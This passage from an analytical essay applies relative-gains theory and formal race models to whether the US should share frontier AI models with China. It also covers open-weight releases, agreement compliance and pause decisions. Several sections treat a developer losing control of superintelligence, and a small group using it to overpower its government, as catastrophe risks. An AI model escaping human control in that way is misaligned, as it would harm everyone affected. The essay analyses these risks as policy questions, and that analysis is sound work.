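A leader that goes by the average accepts as long as k, the weight it puts on relative gains, is below 2. A leader that goes by the worst case accepts only if k is below 0.67, so it behaves as though it cared three times as much about relative gains. An outsider who saw it refuse could easily think it was acting out of rivalry when it was only being cautious.

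The average is also higher than Grieco's own description of states implies. If the laggard gains only 5, the formula includes a bonus for the leader's wider lead. A purely defensive state doesn't value a wider lead, so it would value that outcome at 10 instead of 15. Its average over the two cases is then 2.5, half the earlier figure, and it refuses to share once k passes 1.33. Uncertainty makes such a state less willing to share even if it isn't especially cautious.

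Judging a deal by its worst case is easier to defend for model weights than for trade. A government that signs hundreds of trade deals can expect its errors to roughly cancel out, but it might hand a frontier model to its main rival only once. Still, a strict worst-case rule ignores the odds. It would reject the deal even if the chance of the higher figure were 1 per cent, which would make the laggard's average gain only 5.2. A better test, based on Powell's model, is whether a gain of 25 would let the laggard profit from force. If it would not, the leader can tolerate having guessed wrong.

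Finding out more before deciding could make sharing more or less likely, depending on how the leader handles uncertainty. If a test could reveal which figure was right, either leader would share if it was 5 and refuse if it was 25. Both would then share half the time, whereas without the test the cautious leader would never share and the leader that went by the average always would. Both would still benefit from the test, because each would avoid a mistake.

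### What an offer or a refusal gives away

The laggard usually knows better than the leader what a transfer would be worth to it, and its answer to an offer reveals some of this. Take a leader that asks for 6 points in cash and, at k = 1, subtracts from its own gain the full amount by which the laggard gains more. A laggard that values the model at 5 will refuse, while one that values it at 25 will accept and gain 19. The deal therefore goes through only in the second case, where it is worth 6 − (19 − 6) = −7 to the leader. A leader that averaged over both cases would expect the laggard to gain 9 and would wrongly value the deal at 6 − (9 − 6) = 3. To avoid losing when the laggard accepts, the leader would need to ask for at least 8.3.

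A laggard that turns down the leader's model at a good price may secretly have a comparable one. But it may also lack the chips to run the leader's model or suspect that the leader would deliver a crippled copy, so a refusal is only weak evidence that the laggard has a secret model.

The laggard may also revise its estimate of the gap based on whether the leader offers to share. A leader that offers its best public model probably has a better one in reserve, so the laggard may conclude that it is further behind than it thought. If the leader refuses, the laggard might infer that the lead is thin and depends on this one model. But leaders also refuse for commercial and political reasons, so that inference will often be wrong.

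### What knowing the gap does to a race

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a formal model to examine whether states are better off knowing where they stand. In the model, two states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each starts with some capability and chooses how much to invest in safety, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety. The winner then uses the technology. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the technology has a 70 per cent chance of working, and otherwise a disaster harms both states equally.

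A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins safely, the state gets 1 − η, where η (eta) is "enmity", or how much worse it is to lose than to win. At an enmity of 0.9, a rival's safe victory is worth only 0.1 to the state, hardly better than a disaster.

Better performance makes winning more likely but not certain. A state with performance a beats a rival with performance b with probability

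1 / (1 + e^(−m(a − b)))

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. A state ahead by half a point wins 73 per cent of the time if m is 2 and more than 99 per cent of the time if m is 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in new fields, where luck matters a lot, and high when researchers know what to do and only have to do it first.

In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work. The United States spent heavily on the project and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

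The model compares three situations. In the first, states do not know even their own capability, so neither can tell whether cutting corners on safety would help it win. In the second, each state knows only its own capability, and weak states take big risks because they assume they are behind. In the third, each state knows both capabilities. Revealing capabilities can therefore reduce or increase risk. States that discover they are far apart can relax, because extra speed would hardly change who wins, while states that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead.

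Decisiveness determines which effect is larger. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when the decisiveness parameter, m, is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Ignorance of even one's own capability is always at least as safe as private knowledge, but no government would choose it.

Secrecy can lead a state to overestimate its rival and race to catch up, as the United States did in the late 1950s. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev said that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Publicly demonstrating progress can also spur a close competitor. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in autumn 1957, President Eisenhower, who had not been in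 a hurry, gave the American satellite programme priority.

Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case for each combination of large or small gap and public or private knowledge, so these cases are illustrations rather than tests. The model is about cuts in safety, but the missile case shows a faster build-up more clearly.

### What a transfer does in the same model

The effect of one state giving capability to another can be calculated from the payoffs in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, though they do not calculate it. The table gives the chance of disaster when both states know both capabilities and enmity is 0.9. A gap of 1 means the leader could be completely safe and still keep level with a laggard that spent nothing on safety.

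| Decisiveness (m) | No gap | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 56% | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 78% | 53% | 9% |

In a decisive race, a transfer that narrows the gap is dangerous for everyone. At m = 10, halving the gap from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of disaster from 9 to 53 per cent. The leader's expected payoff falls from 0.89 to 0.43 and the laggard's from 0.11 to 0.08, so the laggard would do better to decline the transfer. This argument against sharing does not depend on k. At m = 2 it no longer holds, and closing the gap completely removes the small remaining risk.

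The calculation assumes that both states keep racing after the transfer. A bargain in which the laggard stops racing would avoid the problem, but Stafford and Trager found such bargains possible only at some gap sizes. Emery-Xu and colleagues also think agreements could use shared technology to keep weak laggards out of the race. The worst deal in this model brings the laggard close to the leader without placing any conditions on what it does next.

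It is hard to say which row describes AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is high when states expect rapid progress and feel sure how to achieve it. Many AI developers are confident, because more computing power has reliably produced better models. But Chinese models are only months behind, even though Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Extra resources have so far produced a fairly small lead, which suggests moderate decisiveness. If AI begins to do most of the work of improving AI, a small lead could settle the race and m would rise sharply.

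In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues worried that hype about language models would make states race harder than the facts justified, since experts at the time thought human-level AI was decades away. AI has advanced so quickly since then that the experts' estimate is much less reassuring.

### Would better measurement help?

Better measurement of the gap would make sharing easier if the main obstacle is a cautious leader that assumes the worst, but it could make sharing harder if it reveals a close race. The estimates of four to eight months don't show whether the present race is close in the model's sense, because that depends on how long safety work takes. A leader with a six-month lead could complete two months of careful testing and stay ahead, but would fall behind if the testing took a year.

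Perceptions of the gap can also change quickly. According to Axios, American AI leaders and officials had taken comfort in estimates of a 6 to 12 month lead until Kimi K3 came out in July and "jolted Silicon Valley". DW reported accusations of intellectual property theft and asked whether tensions could escalate. The alarm fits the model's prediction that states become more competitive when they find themselves close, though reacting angrily is different from cutting safety. Within a week, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was still well behind in hacking. This more careful measurement made the gap look larger, at least in the field that matters most for security, and so gave Washington less reason to panic.

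Washington can also measure a good deal without publishing anything. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so American officials could compare what China already has with a model they were thinking of sharing. That would help with the question of 5 or 25 without telling Beijing how close it is. China can't examine closed American models in the same way. But neither side can be sure what the other is holding back, and any such comparison would fail if a partner hid its best model.

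Publishing the size of a lead only when it is large, to discourage the laggard from racing, works badly once the laggard understands the policy. If a leader with a large lead always proves it, the laggard will take silence to mean that the lead is small and will race harder.

An agreement on how both sides will behave could change this. The states in the model cannot make agreements, but Emery-Xu and colleagues note that when states can, information can help them by letting each base its conduct on what the other does. A leader and a laggard that had already agreed to limits on racing would need good measurements to check that both were complying. If they instead measured first and found they were nearly level, each would have a stronger reason to speed up before negotiations began.

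## Do more players weaken the concern?

The argument so far has assumed only two states, the leader and the laggard. With more states, one that gains less from a deal than its partner can still improve its position relative to most others, because both partners gain on every state outside the deal. The political scientist Duncan Snidal (1991) concluded in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that relative gains block cooperation between two states but matter much less among several.

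### From two states to five

Suppose state A cares only about its own gain minus the average gain of all the other states. As in the drug-research example, a deal would give A 10 points, state B 16, and everyone else nothing. With two states, A's score is 10 − 16 = −6, so it refuses. Adding a third state lowers the others' average gain to 8 and raises A's score to 2. With five states, the average is 4 and A's score is 6.

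| Number of states | A's score | Most B can gain for each point A gains | Value of k with the same limit between two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −6 | 1 | Infinite |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 9 | 0.13 |

The last column expresses the effect as a value of k in Grieco's formula. In a world of five states, a state that cares only about relative gains accepts the same deals as a state with a k of one third in a world of two.

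Refusing also becomes riskier. If A turns B down when there are only two states, both stay at zero, but if there are three, B may offer the same terms to C. The other two states would then gain 13 on average, and A would score −13 instead of the 2 it could have had. A state may therefore join a deal that favours its partner to avoid being left out.

Snidal found that even between two states, concern about relative gains matters much less if the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. With the payoffs used earlier for the stag hunt, for example, a hunter had a reason to desert only if k was above 2.

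### Whose gains count

An average gives a gain by Luxembourg the same weight as a gain by a military rival. Grieco had always expected k to depend on the partner, and in the 1993 exchange he complained that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Suppose B accounts for 0.9 of A's concern and all other states share the remaining 0.1. A's score is then 10 − 0.9 × 16 = −4.4, however many other states there are. A would accept the deal only if B accounted for less than 0.625 of its concern.

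According to Grieco and colleagues, Snidal defended his result with an additional proof meant to show that the effect of numbers does not depend on the assumptions Grieco disliked. In the example, the answer depends on whether a new state changes the 0.9, B's share of A's concern. A harmless newcomer does not change it. But if the newcomer is a second great power, and A worries about it so much that B's share falls to 0.5, A's score becomes 10 − 8 = 2 and A accepts. Additional states therefore help cooperation when A fears them too.

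Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, objected to two other assumptions. Snidal assumed that states compare gains in absolute amounts, but Mosher thought they compare percentages. This is reasonable if gains matter because of power, since 16 extra points do more for a state that starts with 50 than for one that starts with 200. Mosher also objected to adding states as if they came from nowhere, since a new state usually appears because an old one has broken up, as the Soviet Union did.

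Together these changes can cancel the effect of adding players. Suppose A and B each start with 100 points, so the deal raises A by 10 per cent and B by 16 per cent, and A's score is −6. Then B splits into two states with 50 points each, and A makes the same deal with one of them, whose 16 points are now a gain of 32 per cent. The other gains nothing, so the two states' average gain is still 16 per cent and A's score is still −6. If gains were counted in points, A's score after the split would be 2.

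The example exaggerates a little, because it assumes that A worries as much about a state half its size as about an equal. Mosher concludes more cautiously that relative gains can still inhibit cooperation under many conditions as the number of states rises. For AI, the point about percentages seems right, since a leader's advantage probably depends on the ratio between its capability and its rival's. The point about break-ups does not apply, because a third AI power would most likely be a country that had built up its own industry, and neither the United States nor China would shrink as a result.

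### Fewer reasons to fear, or less use in refusing

Liberman similarly argued that in a multipolar world, one with several great powers, a state is unlikely to make itself safer by cutting back trade with a partner. Alliances shift, and the partner it weakens this year might be an ally it needs in five years. He also expected trade between the states that threaten each other most to give neither much advantage over the other. He thought earlier studies had exaggerated the problem by failing to separate policies meant to protect security from policies meant to protect prosperity, a criticism that applies to much of the FSX evidence.

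His own cases were British trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second, and he concluded that relative economic gains were not very important in either. As Grinberg (2021) summarises him in *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies*, states worry more about the gains of a partner that is near, powerful, hostile and armed for attack. American defence planners, at least, see China as powerful, hostile and armed for attack. China is not near, but distance matters little in a cyberattack.

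But a government can be very worried about a rival's gains and still keep trading with it. Kim (2022), in *Compound Containment*, argues that a leading power restricts trade with a challenger only when it can make the challenger lose more than it loses itself. That depends on whether each has other trading partners, and Kim uses this to explain why Britain kept trading with Germany before 1914 while the United States cut off Japan. On this reasoning, Britain may have worried about German gains but judged that a trade war would hurt it more than Germany.

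In the drug-research deal, the laggard gains 6 points more than the leader if the leader accepts. Suppose a third country would sell the laggard a slightly worse model worth 12 points. If the leader refuses, it gains nothing and the laggard gains 12, so the gap between their gains doubles. Any substitute worth more than 6 points makes refusal counterproductive, even for a leader that cares only about the gap.

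Britain's conduct during the First World War fits this reasoning well. Grinberg found that Britain began the war restricting only 20 per cent of the goods it would eventually stop from reaching the enemy, and that it allowed some trade until 1 October 1918. Grinberg's main explanation is that some goods turn into military strength too slowly to affect the war. The later book *Trade in War* adds the role of neutral countries. The great powers had recognised neutrals' right to trade with both sides in the 1856 Declaration of Paris. If neutrals can supply the enemy, a state that cuts off trade bears most of the cost itself and does the enemy much less harm.

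Other players can therefore make cooperation easier in two ways. When there are more rivals, the leader worries less about any one of them gaining. The leader also achieves less by refusing to share if rivals can turn to other suppliers. These conditions don't always occur together, and they don't in the case of AI.

### Two rivals and several suppliers

The French company Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, but the best downloadable models are Chinese. Epoch AI's estimate puts about 18 per cent of computing capacity outside the United States and China. This is more than China's share, but it is spread across dozens of countries, and American companies presumably own a good part of it.

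The contest for power in AI is much closer to a two-player game than to one with many players. For the United States to accept the deal that gives it 10 and China 16, other countries would have to account for at least 37.5 per cent of its concern, and it is hard to think of any that come close. A French company that drew level with OpenAI would change this very little, because the United States does not expect to fight France. India or a united Europe might change it more by becoming an independent military AI power.

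Snidal thought that concern about relative gains could still influence who cooperates with whom if a few states dominate world politics. With the weights used above, a deal that gave the United States 10 points and France 16 would score at least 10 − 0.1 × 16 = 8.4, compared with −4.4 for the same deal with China. The leader would share with friends and refuse its rival. It might even share more with friends than it otherwise would, since that widens its lead over the rival, provided the friends keep the model weights secure.

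The AI market looks different because a country that cannot get a model from one American company can often get something similar from another, or download a Chinese one. An American refusal to share an older model therefore does little harm to other countries, and even less to China, which makes its own. Chips are harder to replace, because Huawei produces much less computing power than Nvidia. In 2022, Kim doubted that broad trade restrictions could hurt China more than the United States, because China had so many other trading partners. Advanced chips may be one of the exceptions, as oil was for Japan.

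More players also make one kind of deal harder. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader shares technology and the laggard stops racing. Suppose the leader's chance of winning is twice any rival's. Against one rival it wins two thirds of the time, so the rival's withdrawal adds 33 percentage points. Against two rivals it wins half the time, and one rival's withdrawal raises that to two thirds, so the leader gains only 17 points for sharing the same technology. Zagare reaches a similar conclusion about restraint in general in *Multilateral Arms Races*, where he argues that adding even a third state compounds the difficulties of a two-state race many times over. He thinks all the states could still rationally pause if some of them would benefit from pausing together, whatever the rest did. The United States and China are the obvious candidates for that group, since a pause by both would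 cover nearly the whole frontier.

### Publishing a model shares it with everyone

Snidal's result is no reason to expect companies to publish their best models' weights, as Chinese companies do. More players weaken the concern because the partners to a deal gain relative to the states outside it, and an open release leaves no state outside. If publishing a model is worth 4 points to the state it comes from and 6 to each of the others, the first state's relative gain is 4 − 6 = −2, however many other states there are.

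The result changes if the country releasing the model is behind. The leader already has better models, so a free one helps it much less than it helps a country with none. Suppose China puts 0.9 of its concern on the United States and 0.1 on everyone else. If a Chinese release is worth 4 points to China, 1 to the United States and 6 to each other country, China's score is 4 − 0.9 − 0.6 = 2.5. Now suppose the United States puts 0.9 of its concern on China and 0.1 on everyone else. If it published its best model, gaining 4 itself while every other country, including China, gained 6, its score would be 4 − 5.4 − 0.6 = −2. Concern about relative gains could therefore explain why Chinese companies publish their best models and American companies mostly do not.

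It would also explain a change of policy as the laggard catches up. In this example, China should stop publishing once a release is worth more than about 3.8 points to the United States. There are some signs of this. In a November report written with the House Select Committee on China, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that new licences require some large commercial users of Chinese models to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The licences could just as well reflect a desire for payment.

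The Chinese government describes its reasons in terms of fairness and development. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 said that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposed exclusive groups that hold others back. Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI should not be reserved for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and products, particularly with developing countries. These reasons may well be sincere, but they also suit a country that is behind in AI, because the leader's margin is smaller if everyone has good AI.

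Other official language is more competitive. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committee reads this as a plan to make other countries dependent. That is a fair reading of the researchers' phrase, but researchers don't set policy. The State Council does, but most governments want influence from their exports, and the committee was making a case against the models.

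The companies also have their own motives. Publishing their models builds their reputation and attracts foreign users. Those users can run the models on their own chips, which must appeal to developers short of computing power.

### Why a leader might turn down a free model

American companies have taken up the offer. The committee examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and found that they and others choose Chinese models because these are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. This does not count against the relative gains argument, which is about states, because a firm that wants to lower its costs has little reason to care how its purchase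 affects Chinese power.

The committee calls the trend a security risk. It cites the precedent of telecoms equipment that small American carriers bought from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. A model would be harder to trace than a radio on a tower, because a developer can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The committee worries about hidden behaviour in the models and about what Beijing could demand once American companies relied on them.

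Dependence is a disadvantage, but a smaller one for a downloaded model than for equipment that needs a supplier's parts and updates, because nobody can switch off a file that a company already holds. If it were cut off, the company would lose access to later versions. It could move to another model, though the committee says this can take months of work.

The committee's other main concern is hacking. An American developer reported in September that the newest open model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete cyber exploits unaided about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which was five months older. The committee takes this as proof that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind, though AISI had already measured a lag of roughly five months. It also cites reports that the hackers who broke into several South Korean banks this autumn used a Chinese tool running on a DeepSeek model.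 These are good reasons to repair vulnerable software, but not to stop Airbnb from using a Chinese model for customer service, because attackers can download the weights whatever Airbnb does.

If the United States refused Chinese models, it would also be like a country that cuts off wartime trade while neutrals carry on. American firms would pay more, while firms everywhere else would keep the cheap models. China would lose some influence and perhaps some licence fees, but only in one market. This may be why the committee's first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The same month, *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggested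 that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

An American open model would reach China too. If it were no better than what Chinese companies already publish, China would learn little from it, but American firms would have little reason to switch to it unless it were cheaper. A model good enough to win them back on quality would probably also help Chinese developers.

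## Does a shared risk of catastrophe weaken the concern?

An AI disaster could reach every country. If a developer lost control of a very powerful model, or a race to build one set off a nuclear war, the leading and trailing states could both be ruined, which would make the leader's advantage worthless. A state that takes this danger seriously might accept a deal that favours its rival if it made disaster less likely. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that the United States and China share an interest in human survival, but that between the best and worst outcomes their interests diverge over "relative gains and the distribution of power".

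Grieco's formula can include a shared risk of catastrophe. At k = 2, the leader refused the drug-research deal because it was worth 10 − 2 × 6 = −2 to the leader. Suppose the deal also lowers the chance of a catastrophe in which each side would lose 100 points. Each percentage point of reduction is worth 1 point to each side, so the gap between their gains stays at 6. The leader now accepts if the deal lowers the chance by more than 2 percentage points. At k = 10, the deal would have to lower it by more than 50 percentage points.

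A shared danger does not change k, the weight a state gives to relative gains. It adds an equal gain for both sides from avoiding the danger, which may or may not outweigh the relative loss. A state that cared only about the gap between itself and its rival would ignore the danger, because a catastrophe that ruined both would leave them equal. The shared danger is also a reason to make a deal only if the deal lowers the risk, and it is not obvious that giving a rival a powerful model would do that.

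### Keeping or breaking an agreement

Aarne and Petrie modelled two powers that have agreed on rules for AI development, either of which could break them in secret. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning the race that would follow a breach is worth U(W), while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Breaking the agreement pays if

P(win) × (1 − P(doom)) × U(W) > 1

P(win) is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins the race if there is no catastrophe, and P(doom) is the chance of catastrophe. If P(win) is 0.6 and winning is worth 2, a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe makes breaking the agreement worth 1.08, which is more than complying is worth. A 20 per cent risk lowers that to 0.96, and complying becomes the better choice. The table shows the level of risk above which this happens.

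| Chance that the first to break the rules wins | Winning is worth 1.5 | Winning is worth 2 | Winning is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 60% | 0% | 17% | 58% |
| 80% | 17% | 38% | 69% |
| 100% | 33% | 50% | 75% |

The bottom row is 1 − 1/U(W), the level of risk above which a state does better by complying, however good its odds of winning. Aarne and Petrie put this limit at 1/U(W), which does not follow from their own condition. The two formulas give the same limit when winning is worth 2, but not when it is worth 4. Their limit is then 25 per cent, yet at a 30 per cent risk a state with a 90 per cent chance of winning would still get about 2.5 by breaking the agreement, compared with 1 by complying.

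Aarne and Petrie think it reasonable to value winning at no more than 1.5 and to put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. With those values, the agreement holds as long as the first to break it has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They expect the risk to be higher without international coordination.

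The paper has much less evidence for the value of winning, which is where concern about relative gains enters the model, because a state that badly wants to be ahead will value victory more. The paper also suggests that joining could make sense for a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning. However, if winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, that leader would get 1.08 by staying out and 1 by joining. It would join only if the risk was above about 17 per cent.

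The model probably overstates how well agreements would hold. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the state with a 60 per cent chance of a victory worth 2 would comply only at a risk above 29 per cent. The model also assumes that the agreement removes all the danger. If a 5 per cent risk remained, compliance would be worth 0.95, and the state would do better by breaking the rules at a 20 per cent risk, even with losing worth 0.

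### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

Advocates of racing often describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* starts from such payoffs and revises them in three steps.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting payoffs | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Final payoffs | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The paper lowers the value of a mutual race because racing adds to several dangers, including loss of control, misuse and preventive war, and leaves less time to deal with them. If racing doubled the speed of development, safety researchers would have half as long to work with each generation of models. The paper also lowers the value of racing alone, because the winner might never get far enough ahead to dominate a rival that could steal its model weights or sabotage its data centres. Finally, it raises the value of mutual restraint,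 since cooperation could reduce these dangers directly.

The final payoffs describe a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, so each state prefers to hold back if the other does.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches the same conclusion from its opponents' main premise, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival might go to war to stop the project. A technology that could defeat a superpower would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government. The paper's illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone.

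Concern about relative gains can turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma, as it did for the two hunters. With the final payoffs of *Against racing to AGI*, Grieco's formula makes racing alone worth 3 + 3k, which is better than mutual restraint once k passes 0.67. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, racing alone is worth 2 + 2k and becomes better once k passes 4. *Against racing to AGI* warns readers not to put much weight on its numbers beyond their order. But how much rivalry mutual restraint would survive depends on how much worse a race is than a pause, which the order alone doesn't show.

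Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections need not be perfect, because a state should hold back as long as it is confident enough that its rival will too. With their payoffs, a state that ignores relative gains needs to see only an 11 per cent chance that its rival will hold back, while a state that weighs them at k = 2 needs to see a 56 per cent chance.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a rational state would go ahead. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control itself, whether or not China keeps control. It therefore builds, but an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent would be enough to change its decision. The physicist Arthur Compton reasoned differently when his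 colleagues worried that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He said that Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of mankind. Katzke and Futerman do not expect states to think like him.

*Against racing to AGI* takes no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. It considers such certainty unrealistic, partly because a state that starts racing gives its rival a reason to follow.

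### How costly a catastrophe would have to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad losing control of superintelligence would have to be before a pause served each side. In its model, a leader and a laggard each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that pauses takes full precautions, which slow it down, though it can still win. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. Winning and keeping control is worth 1. Losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both sides suffer a loss of C.

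If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ (delta) is the capability gap and σ (sigma) is uncertainty about the technology. Given that the other side pauses, a state does better to pause too if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1

where L is its own chance of losing when both pause. A similar formula covers the case where the other side races. The table applies both formulas with W at 1, so that the winner takes everything, and σ at 0.1. Its entries are the lowest values of C at which each side pauses.

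| Gap | Leader's chance of winning | Leader, if laggard pauses | Laggard, if leader pauses | Leader, if laggard races | Laggard, if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 0 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 0 | 3.9 | 0 | 17.8 |

A leader far ahead can accept a pause because it will probably win anyway. The laggard would almost certainly lose if both paused, so a catastrophe has to be much worse before it gives up the chance to overtake. With a gap of 0.2, a loss of control has to be 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good before both will pause, and that threshold depends only on what the laggard will accept. Realists expect the leader to be the reluctant party instead, because they have in mind deals that would shrink its lead.

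If a catastrophe would do enough harm, both states pause whatever the other does. If it would do less, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. When the harm is moderate and one state is far ahead, the leader pauses and the laggard races. When the harm is low enough, both usually race. Pausing becomes easier if less depends on winning (a lower W) or if nobody is sure how to build superintelligence (a higher σ). For two equal states, the level of harm needed for a pause falls from 1.6 to about 0.8 if W drops to 0.7 or σ doubles.

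### From restraint to sharing

Each of these models is about racing, pausing or keeping an agreement, all of which a leader can do without giving capability away. During a pause, it keeps its model weights, training methods and most of its lead. Katzke and Futerman think other states could check a pause by watching for the enormous data centres that superintelligence would need, which would expose few secrets, far fewer than sharing a model would. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader does share technology, but in exchange for the laggard's restraint.

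Roussel and colleagues do not consider transfers, but their model suggests one possible reason for them. A laggard that catches up has less to lose by pausing. Suppose the harm from a loss of control is 3 and the gap is 0.2, so the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader could then share enough to close the gap.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
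| No transfer | 5.7% | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Transfer, then both pause | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Transfer, then both race | 15% | −0.03 | −0.03 |

The transfer can remove the danger or nearly triple it. At best the leader gains 0.05 and the laggard 0.35, so by Grieco's formula a leader with a k above about 0.16 would refuse. Even a leader indifferent to relative losses (a k of zero) should share only if it is at least 91 per cent sure that both will then pause. If the harm from a loss of control were less than about 2.2, the leader would be slightly worse off even if both paused. In this model, a large shared danger can therefore justify sharing, but only if the leader cares very little about relative losses and is nearly certain that the laggard will pause.

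A transfer could also give a careless developer more powerful AI. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when this would make a disaster more likely. Two states learn about a dangerous technology over time, and each can deploy it now or wait to understand it better. In one example, the laggard's best version has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time the laggard deploys it. If the laggard caught up, it could deploy an equally powerful version with a 1 per cent chance. A disaster reduces each side's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's utility by e (enmity), which is always less than 1.

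In this model, helping the laggard catch up makes everyone safer if enmity is high and the laggard already has a decent chance of winning with its current technology. Such a laggard will cut corners on safety anyway, so giving it a safer version reduces the danger. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to win by cutting corners, it prefers to wait. Catching up then gives it a reason to deploy, which raises the risk. If enmity is very low, neither side deploys until the technology is safe, so catching up does no harm.

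China is probably closer to the capable, hostile laggard than to the weak one, since its best models are only months behind. But Stafford and colleagues caution against treating their result as general advice to narrow or widen gaps. They think reducing enmity may be more effective, and doing so never raises the risk in their model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' model gave nearly the opposite result for a decisive race between bitter rivals, because there, gaining capability only makes a laggard faster. Stafford and colleagues assume that knowledge also makes a technology of a given power safer to use. That assumption fits sharing a thoroughly tested AI model better than sharing methods for training a bigger one, though it fits less well if the recipient removes the model's safeguards.

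Sharing safety research, a seemingly obvious compromise, can raise the risk of disaster when enmity is low. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with enmity (e) at 0.3, both states avoid the most powerful version they could build when each use carries a 21 per cent chance of disaster. If research cuts that chance to 16 per cent, they deploy it at every stage of the race, and the overall risk rises. Bitter rivals may already be using the riskiest version, in which case safer technology makes a disaster less likely. The case for sharing safety research is therefore stronger between enemies than between mild competitors, provided the research does not also make the rival's models more capable.

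Brundage and Werner make a simpler suggestion, that the American government pay for large-scale repairs to open-source software. China uses much of the same software, so it would gain too. The repairs would make both countries harder to attack without giving either a better model, though the American government would lose out if it had hoped to exploit the same flaws.

### Whether leaders believe in the danger

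A government acts on the risk it perceives, and two governments may perceive it very differently. Suppose Washington and Beijing each see a 60 per cent chance of winning if they are first to break an agreement, and each values victory at 2. If Beijing puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent, it will comply. If Washington puts it at 5 per cent, breaking the agreement is worth 1.14 to it, more than complying is. Beijing would then have little reason to sign, however worried it was, because the lower of the two estimates determines whether the agreement holds.

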